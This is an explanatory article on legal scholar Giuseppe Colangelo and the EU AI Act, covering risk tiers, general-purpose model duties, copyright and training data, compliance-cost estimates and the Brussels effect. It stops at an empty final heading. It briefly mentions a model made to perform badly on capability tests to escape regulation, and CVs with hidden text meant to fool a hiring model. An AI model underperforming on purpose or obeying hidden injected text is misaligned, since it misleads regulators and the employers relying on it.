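# Giuseppe Colangelo on the EU AI Act and risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence

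## Who Giuseppe Colangelo is and what the AI Act does

Giuseppe Colangelo is an Italian scholar of law and economics who writes on competition policy, intellectual property and the regulation of digital markets. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and uses risk-based regulation, in which rules become stricter as the potential harm becomes more likely or more severe. Colangelo's known comments on the Act concern only the copyright and training data duties it places on the makers of large AI models. His other recent work is mainly about the EU's rules for large digital platforms and the effect of AI on competition.

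### Posts, funding and writings

Colangelo is an associate professor at the University of Basilicata, in southern Italy, and an adjunct professor at LUISS, a private university in Rome, where he teaches a course on markets and regulation. He has held both posts since 2014, according to his *Curriculum vitae*. Since 2017 he has been a fellow of the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum, which Stanford Law School and the University of Vienna run jointly. IME's *Европа в глобалната надпревара* (2025), a Bulgarian report on Europe's digital economy, lists him as an associate of the Istituto Bruno Leoni, an Italian free-market think tank.

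Colangelo's tie to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation, is the most important background for weighing his arguments. He joined as an academic affiliate in 2022, led five of its research projects in 2022 and 2023, and is now a senior scholar there. ICLE also promoted the research behind Colangelo (2025), *A Competition Policy Analysis of Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, the article in which he discusses the AI Act. A note on the article's first page discloses that ICLE receives money from companies, foundations and individuals, including firms whose interests align with the article's ideas and firms whose interests conflict with them. According to the note, the donors attach no conditions and the views are Colangelo's own. The note doesn't name the donors or show whether any of them develop AI models.

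ICLE's 2026 white paper *Groundhog Day for Publishers* deals with the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The paper accepts early evidence that the summaries reduce publishers' traffic. However, it objects to competition authorities trying to secure payment for publishers, and urges them to look for evidence that Google is shutting out rival AI providers. The paper thus favors proof of economic harm before a regulator steps in, though a single white paper is weak evidence of a general ICLE doctrine. It cites several of Colangelo's papers but does not show what he personally thinks of the AI Act.

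His signed writings that bear on the regulation of AI and of the firms that supply it include the following:

- 2021 to 2023: journal articles on the regulation of large platforms, among them "Taming digital gatekeepers" (2021, with M. Cappai), "The European Digital Markets Act and antitrust enforcement" (2022) and "DMA Begins" (2023).
- February 2025: a chapter on the Digital Markets Act in Stagnaro and Năsulea (2025), *Digital Revival?*, a collection from EPICENTER, a network of European free-market think tanks.
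- May 2025: a written submission to the Italian Chamber of Deputies.
- September 2025: the article on copyright and generative AI, in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*.
- February 2026: a working paper for the Stanford and Vienna forum, Colangelo (2026), *AI-Powered Trademark Enforcement and Online Intermediary Liability*, on software that finds counterfeit goods and what it means for the liability of online platforms.
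- 2026: an article in *GRUR International* on bargaining between news publishers and platforms.
- June 2026: a paper with Ariel Ezrachi on AI ecosystems and the enforcement of EU competition law.

The Singapore article has about two pages on the AI Act, all on copyright and training data. No text by Colangelo on the Act as a whole has been found, though one may exist, since he publishes a great deal and in two languages. *Digital Revival?* has a chapter on the Act, separate from those on the Digital Markets Act. The volume's summary includes complaints about vague definitions and burdens on small firms, but nothing in the volume attributes them to Colangelo.

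### Four tiers of risk

On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission explains that it is hard to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, so a rejected job applicant or benefit claimant may be unable to show that they were treated unfairly. The Commission argues that the Act is needed because older laws are insufficient for such cases. It also accepts that most AI systems pose little or no risk, so the Act has four risk tiers and imposes heavy duties only near the top.

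The top tier consists of nine practices that the Act bans outright. One is social scoring, which means grading people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse because of the grade. Others are emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. In 2026, legislators added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Fines for the banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

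High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law in which AI is a safety component, as in robot-assisted surgery. The two groups now have different deadlines.

Under Articles 9 to 15, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must run a risk-management process for as long as the product is in use. It must check that its training data are relevant and examine them for bias. It must also write technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance. The software has to record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened, and come with instructions that an employer can follow. A person must be able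 to oversee the software and override its output. The software must also be appropriately accurate and withstand errors and attacks. Before selling the product, the company must check that it meets these requirements, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. For most listed uses, the company may do this check itself, without an outside inspector.

The employer who buys the software also has duties. The Act calls the seller the *provider* and the employer the *deployer*. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone competent, keep the logs and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them.

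The third tier imposes transparency duties. For example, users of a customer-service chatbot must know that they are talking to a machine. FBK Magazine, published by an Italian research foundation, extends this to articles and videos, whose audience should be able to tell whether AI produced them. The magazine also describes the Act as organised by risk and not by field of application. This is true of the overall design but less so of the high-risk tier, where Annex III lists uses by field, including education, employment and essential services. A use that the drafters did not think of stays outside the list until someone amends it.

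All other AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest tier, for which the Act creates no specific requirements. Even in this tier, companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, a duty that the 2026 amendments kept with small changes, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

### General-purpose models

The four tiers depend on what a system is for, but a general-purpose AI model, such as a language model, can be used in both a spam filter and software that ranks job applicants. The Act therefore places a separate set of duties on the developers of such models, which apply whatever their customers later build. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission roughly defines these models as those that can generate text, speech, images or video and that took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations to train.

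Providers of these models must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give firms that build on the models enough information to understand their abilities and limits. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

The copyright duty builds on a 2019 EU directive that allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Commercial users may do this only if the copyright holder has not opted out. The AI Act requires model providers to adopt a policy for respecting those opt-outs, so a provider that wants to mine a work whose holder has opted out needs the holder's permission. Colangelo describes the link between the two laws as a last-minute addition to the Act.

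Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, though what counts as sufficient is open to interpretation. According to Colangelo, the summary should cover all the training content without going into technical detail, and is meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights. An author who has opted out can do little to enforce that choice without knowing which collections of works a company used.

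The Act classes a smaller group of models as carrying systemic risk, the large-scale risk that legislators attribute to the most capable models. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about 116 days to do that many. The provider must notify the Commission when a model passes this threshold, but may argue that the model does not present systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

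Training computation is a practical stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but as computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold. The website Tech Jack Solutions reported in May 2026 that the research group Epoch AI was tracking more than 30 models above the threshold, up from about 12 in late April. Such a large increase within weeks probably reflects a revised count as well as new models.

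For this group, The DPO Centre's *Compliance with the AI Act* lists additional requirements on model evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. In practice, the provider must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model against theft and tampering.

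### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act's duties take effect in stages, and the EU has changed some of the dates. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Parliament adopted the regulation at first reading on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III would otherwise have begun to apply six days later.

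The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to finish its work. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, and technical standards are supposed to fill such gaps. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that the system complies. Without standards, each company would have had to interpret the Act's general wording itself.

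The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates for high-risk systems and most of the others below. The 2030 dates come from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The deadline for older general-purpose models comes from Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, which predates the Omnibus.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; AI literacy |
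| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins for the rules already in application, including those on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
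| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems |

In early December 2026, the seller of recruitment software is a year away from the duties that take up most of the Act. The company that developed the language model inside that software may have had its own duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Nobody can yet observe how the high-risk rules work in practice, so any figure for their cost is a forecast.

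### Ex ante and ex post rules

Most of the AI Act consists of *ex ante* rules, which set duties before anyone has shown that a particular firm has done harm. A requirement to test a surgical robot before sale is one example. *Ex post* rules apply to conduct afterwards, case by case, and an authority or a claimant has to prove what went wrong. They include the rules that govern a patient's claim for damages and ordinary competition law on the abuse of a dominant position.

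The EU has already moved from ex post to ex ante rules once, for digital platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers", firms the Commission designates because they control an important route between businesses and their users. Its premise, as Stagnaro and Năsulea summarise it, is that ordinary competition rules cannot deal with harmful conduct in digital markets.

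Colangelo, a critic of the DMA, writes often about how ex ante rules of its kind relate to antitrust, which is enforced ex post. He does not treat one approach as good law and the other as bad. In his 2026 trademark paper, he argues that AI could strengthen both ex post enforcement against counterfeiters, by removing illegal listings once they appear, and ex ante enforcement, by keeping them off a platform. His copyright proposal leans towards the ex post approach, since courts and policymakers would ask whether AI-generated content actually competes with the works of human creators.

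## Legal argument: risk tiers, general-purpose models and copyright

Colangelo has published no known opinion on whether the AI Act's tiers correspond to actual risk, but other scholars have. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, thinks risk-based regulation is the right way to govern AI but objects that much of the Act isn't risk-based.

### Where the Act departs from risk

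Ebers argues that legislators had very little evidence for ranking uses of AI by the likelihood and severity of harm. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and admitted that robust evidence was scarce. Parliament and the member states then added bans and high-risk uses with little or no justification. The Act contains criteria for changing the Annex III list of high-risk uses, but no official document explains how they were used to draw up the original list. Ebers calls the outcome a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

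Because Annex III classifies software by area of use, it can cover tools that do little harm, such as a program that finds duplicate entries in a dataset. The provider may claim an exemption, but has to document why the system qualifies. Meanwhile, a health app that doesn't legally count as a medical device can escape the high-risk rules even if its advice could injure a patient. Ebers also lists autonomous weapons and self-driving cars among the dangerous systems that the Act leaves out. These examples are weaker because their absence from the Act doesn't leave them unregulated. National security is a matter for the member states, and cars have their own safety laws.

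Ebers also objects that the Act addresses risks without weighing benefits. Suppose an opaque neural network finds tumours more accurately than a program whose reasoning doctors can follow. Under EU medical device law, the manufacturer can argue that the extra accuracy outweighs the opacity. The AI Act also applies to the device, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the argument works there. It might, since Article 9 allows some remaining risk if it is "acceptable", and an authority could consider benefits when deciding what is acceptable.

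The Act's definition of AI is broad enough to include programs that follow fixed rules. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, treats the risk tiers as the remedy because they limit the heavy duties to systems that pose a significant risk. This solves the problem for most software, but not for a company whose predictable scoring formula falls under Annex III and is subject to the same basic duties as a neural network.

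Gil Gasiola also disputes the Commission's picture of a four-level pyramid. The transparency duties, usually drawn as the third level, apply alongside those of the other levels. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and must also tell them that they are talking to a machine. He adds a separate level for systems that operate in a listed area but qualify for the exemption, because they have their own rules.

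A deeper objection is that risk regulation accepts some harm in return for an average benefit across society, while fundamental rights belong to individuals. A recruitment program that rejects one applicant in a hundred because of her ethnic origin isn't acceptable just because the rate is low. Ebers concludes that risk levels are a poor way to protect rights, because an action either violates a right or doesn't. He overstates the contrast, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate limits on many rights, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organisations to assess risks to rights.

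The AI Act also overlaps with other laws. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, both the GDPR and the AI Act may entitle the applicant to an explanation, but the two laws differ on when it is owed and what it must contain. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) conclude that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted but that together they create significant complexity.

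Ebers believes the Commission can repair much of this without new legislation. EU treaties require legal burdens to be proportionate, and he argues this principle also binds the authorities that implement the Act. The Act's vague wording lets them apply it proportionately. For instance, human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks", so Commission guidelines could require less oversight for the fixed scoring formula than for the neural network. The Commission can also remove uses from Annex III or widen the exemptions through delegated acts, amendments that legislators have authorised it to make. Ebers wants it to base such changes on evidence and to treat benefits as a separate criterion.

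Ebers concedes that guidelines cannot remove a contradiction between two statutes, and the 2026 amendments support him. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) described the political deal behind the amendments as the first real acknowledgment that the Act had caused major problems for companies in regulated sectors. Hacker, Kilian and Costas, in *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, favour a more sectoral approach that would put the AI requirements into the law for each type of product.

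### The computing threshold

Ebers finds the rules on systemic risk even harder to reconcile with a risk-based approach. The Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market or on society as a whole, without reference to probability, and relies on the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify the models that pose it.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) it processes. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which exceeds the threshold, while a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and stay below it.

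Ebers points out that risk depends on the quality of the training text, the design of the model and what customers do with it, all of which the calculation leaves out. He cites research in which models trained with less computing matched or outperformed larger ones. A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. Ebers attributes the level of the threshold to lobbying by France and Germany, which wanted to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

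The threshold has practical advantages. A developer knows approximately how much computation training will take before anyone can test the model, and an authority can check the figure against hardware records. Test scores are easier to dispute, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could make its model perform badly on tests. Among models of the same generation, those trained with more computation also tend to be more capable.

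The Act also allows misclassifications to be corrected, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users. Computing power therefore works reasonably well as a first filter, provided that someone examines the models it misses. The lobbying that Ebers describes is a reason to doubt the exact threshold, which the Commission may change or supplement with other benchmarks, but it doesn't show that regulators should ignore computing power.

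### Colangelo's argument on training data

Colangelo begins his criticism of the Act with copyright, largely reporting other scholars' arguments. Several member states expect opt-outs and training summaries to encourage AI companies to buy licences. The critics he cites doubt this because authors don't have to register their works, so a developer may be unable to find the people it should pay. They also argue that a developer faced with many opt-outs may move to a country with looser rules, so Europe would lose the developer and authors would still earn nothing.

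The Act's drafters anticipated such moves. Under recital 106, a provider that sells a model in the EU should respect opt-outs wherever it trained the model. But recitals are not binding, and a country's copyright law normally applies only within that country, so the recital may not prevent relocation.

In May 2025, Colangelo sent the Italian Chamber of Deputies a written submission on bill C. 2316, which became Italy's AI law that autumn. In the submission, he argues for using competition analysis to decide when developers may train AI on copyrighted works, an argument he sets out at length in his Singapore article.

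Colangelo starts from two opposing dangers. The first is that copyright keeps newcomers out of AI. Models need data, much of it protected, and small firms find licences and legal uncertainty harder to bear than large ones do. He qualifies this point, however, because he considers large datasets helpful but not decisive, and unique ones crucial. ICLE's white paper *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* weakens the point further by arguing that data are becoming more abundant and less strategically valuable, and that barriers to entry look lower than authorities had feared. If so, newcomers have less need for free access to protected works, although data may be abundant partly because developers have already used such works without paying.

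The second danger is that generative AI undercuts the people whose work it is trained on. This could eventually harm AI too, because models still need human work for training. Yang and Zhang (2024) examine this trade-off in a two-period economic model in which creators decide how much to produce and developers train on the results. In their model, training without compensation benefits everyone when data are abundant, but it can reduce welfare and even hold back AI development when data are scarce.

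Colangelo uses the three-step test, the treaty rule for exceptions to copyright, to decide between these interests. An exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the "normal exploitation" of the work and must not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. In 2000, a World Trade Organization panel applied the test to a US law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel held that a free use conflicts with normal exploitation if it enters into "economic competition" with the ways copyright holders usually earn money. Colangelo reasons that since the test already depends on competition, courts should apply it using the tools of competition law.

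Colangelo draws on *Magill*, a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1995. Irish and British broadcasters each published a guide to their own programmes and refused to license the listings to a company that wanted to print a single weekly guide to all channels. The Court held that a dominant firm's refusal to license can be unlawful in exceptional circumstances. The listings were indispensable to the new guide, and the broadcasters had no objective reason to refuse. Their refusal excluded all competition in the secondary market for weekly guides and prevented a new product that consumers wanted.

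Colangelo concentrates on the secondary market and new product conditions. He argues that training should be free as long as the output doesn't merely duplicate goods or services that copyright holders already offer. In a later judgment against Microsoft, the EU's General Court relaxed the new product condition to cover technical development in general. He rejects that judgment because he thinks it gave too little protection to the incentive to invest.

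Colangelo wants courts and policymakers to use these ideas when they interpret copyright exceptions, but opposes giving competition authorities a role. Christopher Sprigman, an American copyright scholar whom he cites, similarly wants courts to define markets as they do in antitrust cases. Lim (2026) also proposes market substitution tests for American fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

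Colangelo changes *Magill* considerably. A company that wins access under competition law still pays a fair fee, but under his version it pays nothing. He acknowledges the difference but doesn't explain why authors should bear the cost. He also says that the requirement that the input be indispensable would be easy to meet, because AI needs data. But in *Magill* nobody could produce the guide without those particular listings, whereas a language model can do without almost any single novel.

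He links his test to the AI Act only loosely, describing the Act's copyright duty as one of several national and regional approaches without saying how the test would affect the opt-out. EU law uses the three-step test to restrict exceptions that already exist, so a court could hardly rely on it to permit training that an author has validly refused. Even without an opt-out, the law is unsettled. The European Parliament's *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) finds a mismatch between AI training and the current exceptions for text and data mining, and Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, identifies ambiguities and gaps between the Act and copyright law.

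### One archive, two products

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on a newspaper's archive. The filter uses the articles to learn what ordinary prose looks like, then labels each email as spam or not. The newspaper doesn't sell spam filters, and no reader would cancel a subscription because of one. Under Colangelo's test, the company could train on the archive for free.

The other company builds a news summariser. If the tool condenses the newspaper's reports for people who would otherwise have read the newspaper, it duplicates the newspaper's service and the company needs a licence. An American court reached a similar result in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), which he cites. Ross had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing research tool, and the court held that this was not fair use.

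A summariser that combines fifty newspapers is harder to judge. It competes with each of them, but the weekly guide in *Magill* also competed with each broadcaster's own guide, and the Court still treated it as a new product. Publishers would answer that listings only help people find programmes, while a good summary can replace the article. The test leaves room for both arguments. Italy's communications regulator is looking at the same conflict and has set up a working group on AI, copyright and media pluralism, according to Falcolini, Chiodi and colleagues (2026) in *IP & Competition Law Bulletin*.

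General-purpose models create a further problem because one model can power both products. The developer copies the archive before anyone knows what customers will build, but the test depends on the output. The developer either buys a licence in case a customer builds a summariser, or trains without paying and risks a lawsuit later. This undermines Colangelo's claim that competition analysis would make the law more predictable.

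### Market dilution

The main objection to his proposal is that AI can harm authors without copying or replacing any particular work. If a company trained a model on romance novels and its customers published ten thousand new ones, human novelists would sell fewer copies because readers have limited time and money. This would happen even if none of the new novels resembled an existing book closely enough to count as a duplicate. Lawyers call this market dilution, and a test for duplication would not detect it.

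The US Copyright Office warned in its May 2025 report on AI training that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for works of the same kind as the training data. It argued that fair use analysis should take this harm into account.

American judges disagreed about the dilution theory the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup rejected it, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching children to write well would produce competing books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that dilution could often defeat a fair use defence. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that dilution was happening to them. Both judges sat in the same federal district court, and neither ruling binds other courts.

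Colangelo recognizes part of the problem early in his article, where he notes that cheap, inferior AI content may reduce demand for human work, so that AI would "shrink the market itself" as well as take a share of it. He doesn't return to the point when he sets out his test, and he doesn't discuss either ruling. ICLE comes closer to a reply in its comments to the UK's Intellectual Property Office, where it predicts that AI output will open new markets and that creators will probably benefit from them in the long run. Some creators may well gain, but that does little for a novelist whose sales have fallen unless she is one of them.

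Competition law's test for defining markets fits dilution better than *Magill* does. Authorities ask whether enough buyers would switch from one group of products to another if prices rose slightly. A court could apply this test to human-written and AI-written romance novels as groups, which is closer to Sprigman's approach. Causation would still be difficult. If the developer had left one novelist's books out of the training data, the model would have been almost the same and just as many new novels would have appeared. A levy on AI output, a proposal by other scholars that Colangelo lists, would avoid this problem because it could pay authors collectively without proof that any one book had caused the loss.

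## Figures and cases: compliance costs and influence abroad

Colangelo has published no known estimate of what the AI Act costs developers. In his chapter on the DMA for Stagnaro and Năsulea, he states as a general principle that regulators shouldn't create artificial barriers to entry, such as high administrative and compliance costs. Whether the AI Act creates such barriers is an empirical question, and many of the available figures come from groups with an interest in the answer.

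### The 2021 study and the dispute over totals

The best-known figures come from a study that the Commission ordered before it proposed the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, took a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks each planned requirement would create and priced the staff time. They estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 per system, about 17% of the development cost.

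This is close to a worst case, because it assumes the developer would otherwise do none of the work. Few companies would sell recruitment software without testing its accuracy or writing a manual. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at only €6,000 to €7,000 for a system of the same value, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance.

In July 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had led the Commission's study, replied that the high costs fall mainly on high-risk systems and should not be applied to the whole AI market. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If European companies invest €100 million in AI and 10% of it goes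 into high-risk systems, a 17% surcharge on those systems adds €1.7 million, whereas applying it to the full investment would add €17 million.

The larger total is still cited, for example in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Yet the same article gives a much lower estimate from DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association that wants the Act's deadlines postponed. The association puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, compared with €60.2 billion for the EU's cybersecurity rules.

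*The AI Act* (2022), by the consultancy Intellera, criticises the Commission's impact assessment for calculating compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value, without distinguishing companies that develop AI from those that use it. This method can't show how the burden varies with company size. Intellera therefore modelled a single company with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million in spending on AI research and development. If everything this company developed were high-risk, a 17% surcharge on that spending would cost it about €580,000 a year, or 2.5% of revenue.

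Most of the newer evidence is self-reported by companies. In February 2026, the industry group ACT found that 58% of the EU and UK developers it surveyed had delayed launches because of regulation, according to TechRound's *Experts Comment*. It put the average annual loss from legal uncertainty at between €94,000 and €322,000 per firm. Such losses are plausible, because a company that doesn't know whether its product counts as high-risk can lose money before the rules apply. But the figures are developers' own estimates, and the sample includes British firms, which the Act covers only for their business in the EU.

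### A hiring tool built on another company's model

A company with 15 employees and €2 million in annual revenue might pay for access to another firm's language model and spend €170,000 building a tool that ranks job applicants. Because Annex III lists recruitment, the company would be the provider of a high-risk system even though it didn't train the model. The duties for general-purpose models would stay with the model's developer.

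The company must meet the requirements for the product itself, and it also needs a quality management system. This means written procedures for designing, testing and changing the tool, handling data and reporting serious incidents. It has to monitor the tool after sale and keep the technical documentation for ten years. The figures from Renda and colleagues give this estimate for the product requirements:

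| Requirement | What the company might do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check its test applications for gaps and bias | €2,763 |
| Documentation and records | Describe the tool and build in automatic logs | €4,390 |
| Information | Write instructions for employers | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | Let recruiters question and override a ranking | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Measure errors and try CVs with hidden text meant to fool the model | €10,733 |
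| Total | | €29,277 |

The total is about 1.5% of one year's revenue. The quality management system could cost far more. The same study estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company starting from nothing would therefore spend between €222,000 and €359,000 before its first sale, or 11% to 18% of annual revenue. Most of the disagreement about what the Act costs a small firm is over whether the firm already has such a system, and how elaborate a system an authority would expect from a company of 15 people.

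The study predates the current way of building such products, so some of its figures are probably too high and others too low. The company has no training data of its own to clean, and language models can now draft much of the documentation. But the supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year, and the company would have to repeat its tests each time. Testing for bias may also require data on applicants' ethnic origin or disability, which data protection law restricts. The 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

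A more recent estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system is similar to the study's total. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes it to the Commission without naming the document. The estimate applies to products already subject to safety and quality management rules, which recruitment software generally isn't, so the hiring company should expect to pay more.

### Small firms and scarce capital

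Most of these costs are the same however many copies a company sells. If the hiring company has 50 customers, the €29,277 comes to €586 per customer, while for a competitor with 5,000 customers it would be about €6 each. This is the strongest reason to believe that small firms suffer most, and it doesn't depend on the exact estimate. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* similarly argues that developers of large models have compliance departments that can absorb the work.

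The Act offsets part of this disadvantage. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and pay lower fees for outside assessments. They also get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under an authority's supervision. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small company's maximum fine is the lower of the two, which in this example is €60,000.

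The hiring company benefits most from the relief on quality management. The original Act offered a simplified system only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that the Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments extended this system to all small and medium-sized firms. How much this saves depends on guidelines about what the simplified system must contain.

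The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates that the whole package would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the Commission's savings estimates as one-sided, because other effects, such as greater legal uncertainty, could outweigh the savings. The proposal also extended some of the reliefs for small firms to somewhat larger companies, which narrows the advantage that small firms were meant to gain. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the final changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mainly bought time.

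Even if small firms bear the heaviest burden, that doesn't mean the Act explains why Europe trails the United States in AI. The EPICENTER volume includes both the argument that it does and a rival one, neither by Colangelo. In their chapter on the AI Act, Diana Năsulea and William Hongsong Wang cite Mueller's estimate that a small business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000, or 4% of revenue. That is almost exactly the 2021 study's highest estimate for setting up a new quality management system and maintaining it for a year, so it probably applies to a company that has no such system.

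Năsulea and Wang also present projections in which annual AI investment grows from €41.8 billion in 2025 to €141.8 billion in 2030 in the EU, and from €66.2 billion to €223.7 billion in the United States. They take Europe's "slower growth" as a sign that strict regulation discourages investors. But both series grow about 3.4-fold, so the projected growth rates are nearly the same and only the starting points differ. Their chart also labels the numbers as market size, not investment.

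In a chapter in the same volume, Cécile Philippe attributes Europe's lag to scarce capital. At the end of 2022, companies listed on EU stock exchanges were worth €9.9 trillion, compared with €37.7 trillion on American ones. Pension funds, which can wait years for a return, held assets worth 34% of GDP in the EU in 2021, against an OECD average of 100%. EU businesses spent 1.39% of GDP on research and development in 2022, about half the American share. These figures don't prove that scarce capital is the cause, since investors may also see few promising companies in Europe. But the gap predates the AI Act, so capital explains better than the Act how Europe fell behind, though the Act could still make it harder to catch up.

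### The conditions for a Brussels effect

Colangelo has no known signed statement on the AI Act's influence abroad either. Writing about the DMA, he finds that few countries have followed the EU's example and that the promised Brussels effect hasn't appeared. The volume's unsigned introduction extends this to EU digital law in general, arguing that policymakers expected the world to adopt their standards, but large platforms withheld new services from Europe instead.

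The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for markets beyond its borders. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than two. In the de jure form, other states copy the rules, often after lobbying by companies that already follow them. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sets out her five conditions:

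- **Market size:** the EU market must be too attractive for companies to give up.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the EU must be able to design its rules and enforce them.
- **Stringency:** the rules must be strict enough that a company following them will usually satisfy other countries' laws too.
- **Inelasticity:** regulation must not drive the business elsewhere. Almada describes this as demand that stays about the same when rules tighten.
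- **Non-divisibility:** it must be impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

The last condition holds for some of the AI Act's duties but not others. A developer trains a large language model once, at great expense, and is unlikely to train a second one for Europe, so duties that affect training or safety testing tend to apply to the product sold everywhere. The hiring tool is easier to sell in separate versions. Its maker can register the European version and turn on its notices and logs for European employers, while selling a simpler version in Texas.

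In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the Act would have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect. They thought the de facto effect especially likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. The Commission's draft at that time had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, so they were forecasting the influence of a rather different law. Alex Engler was more cautious that year in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He expected many systems abroad to change, but did not expect EU rules to become the worldwide standard.

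Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI differs from data protection, where Bradford's theory worked best. AI's risks are more uncertain, its market may not be concentrated in a few large companies, and businesses need regulation to persuade customers to trust their products. This last difference could help the EU, because a company might advertise its compliance to customers elsewhere. Crum also finds the Act too procedural and open-ended to be a good template. He expects "experimentalist governance", in which states try different rules and selectively borrow what works.

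Almada gives more practical reasons for doubt. Many countries lack the experts to run such a system, and governments that want digital independence may avoid a European model on principle. Companies can lobby against EU-style rules as well as for them, particularly if they can sell a separate European version. He also questions the stringency condition. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so another state may demand more than the Act does.

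### The record by late 2026

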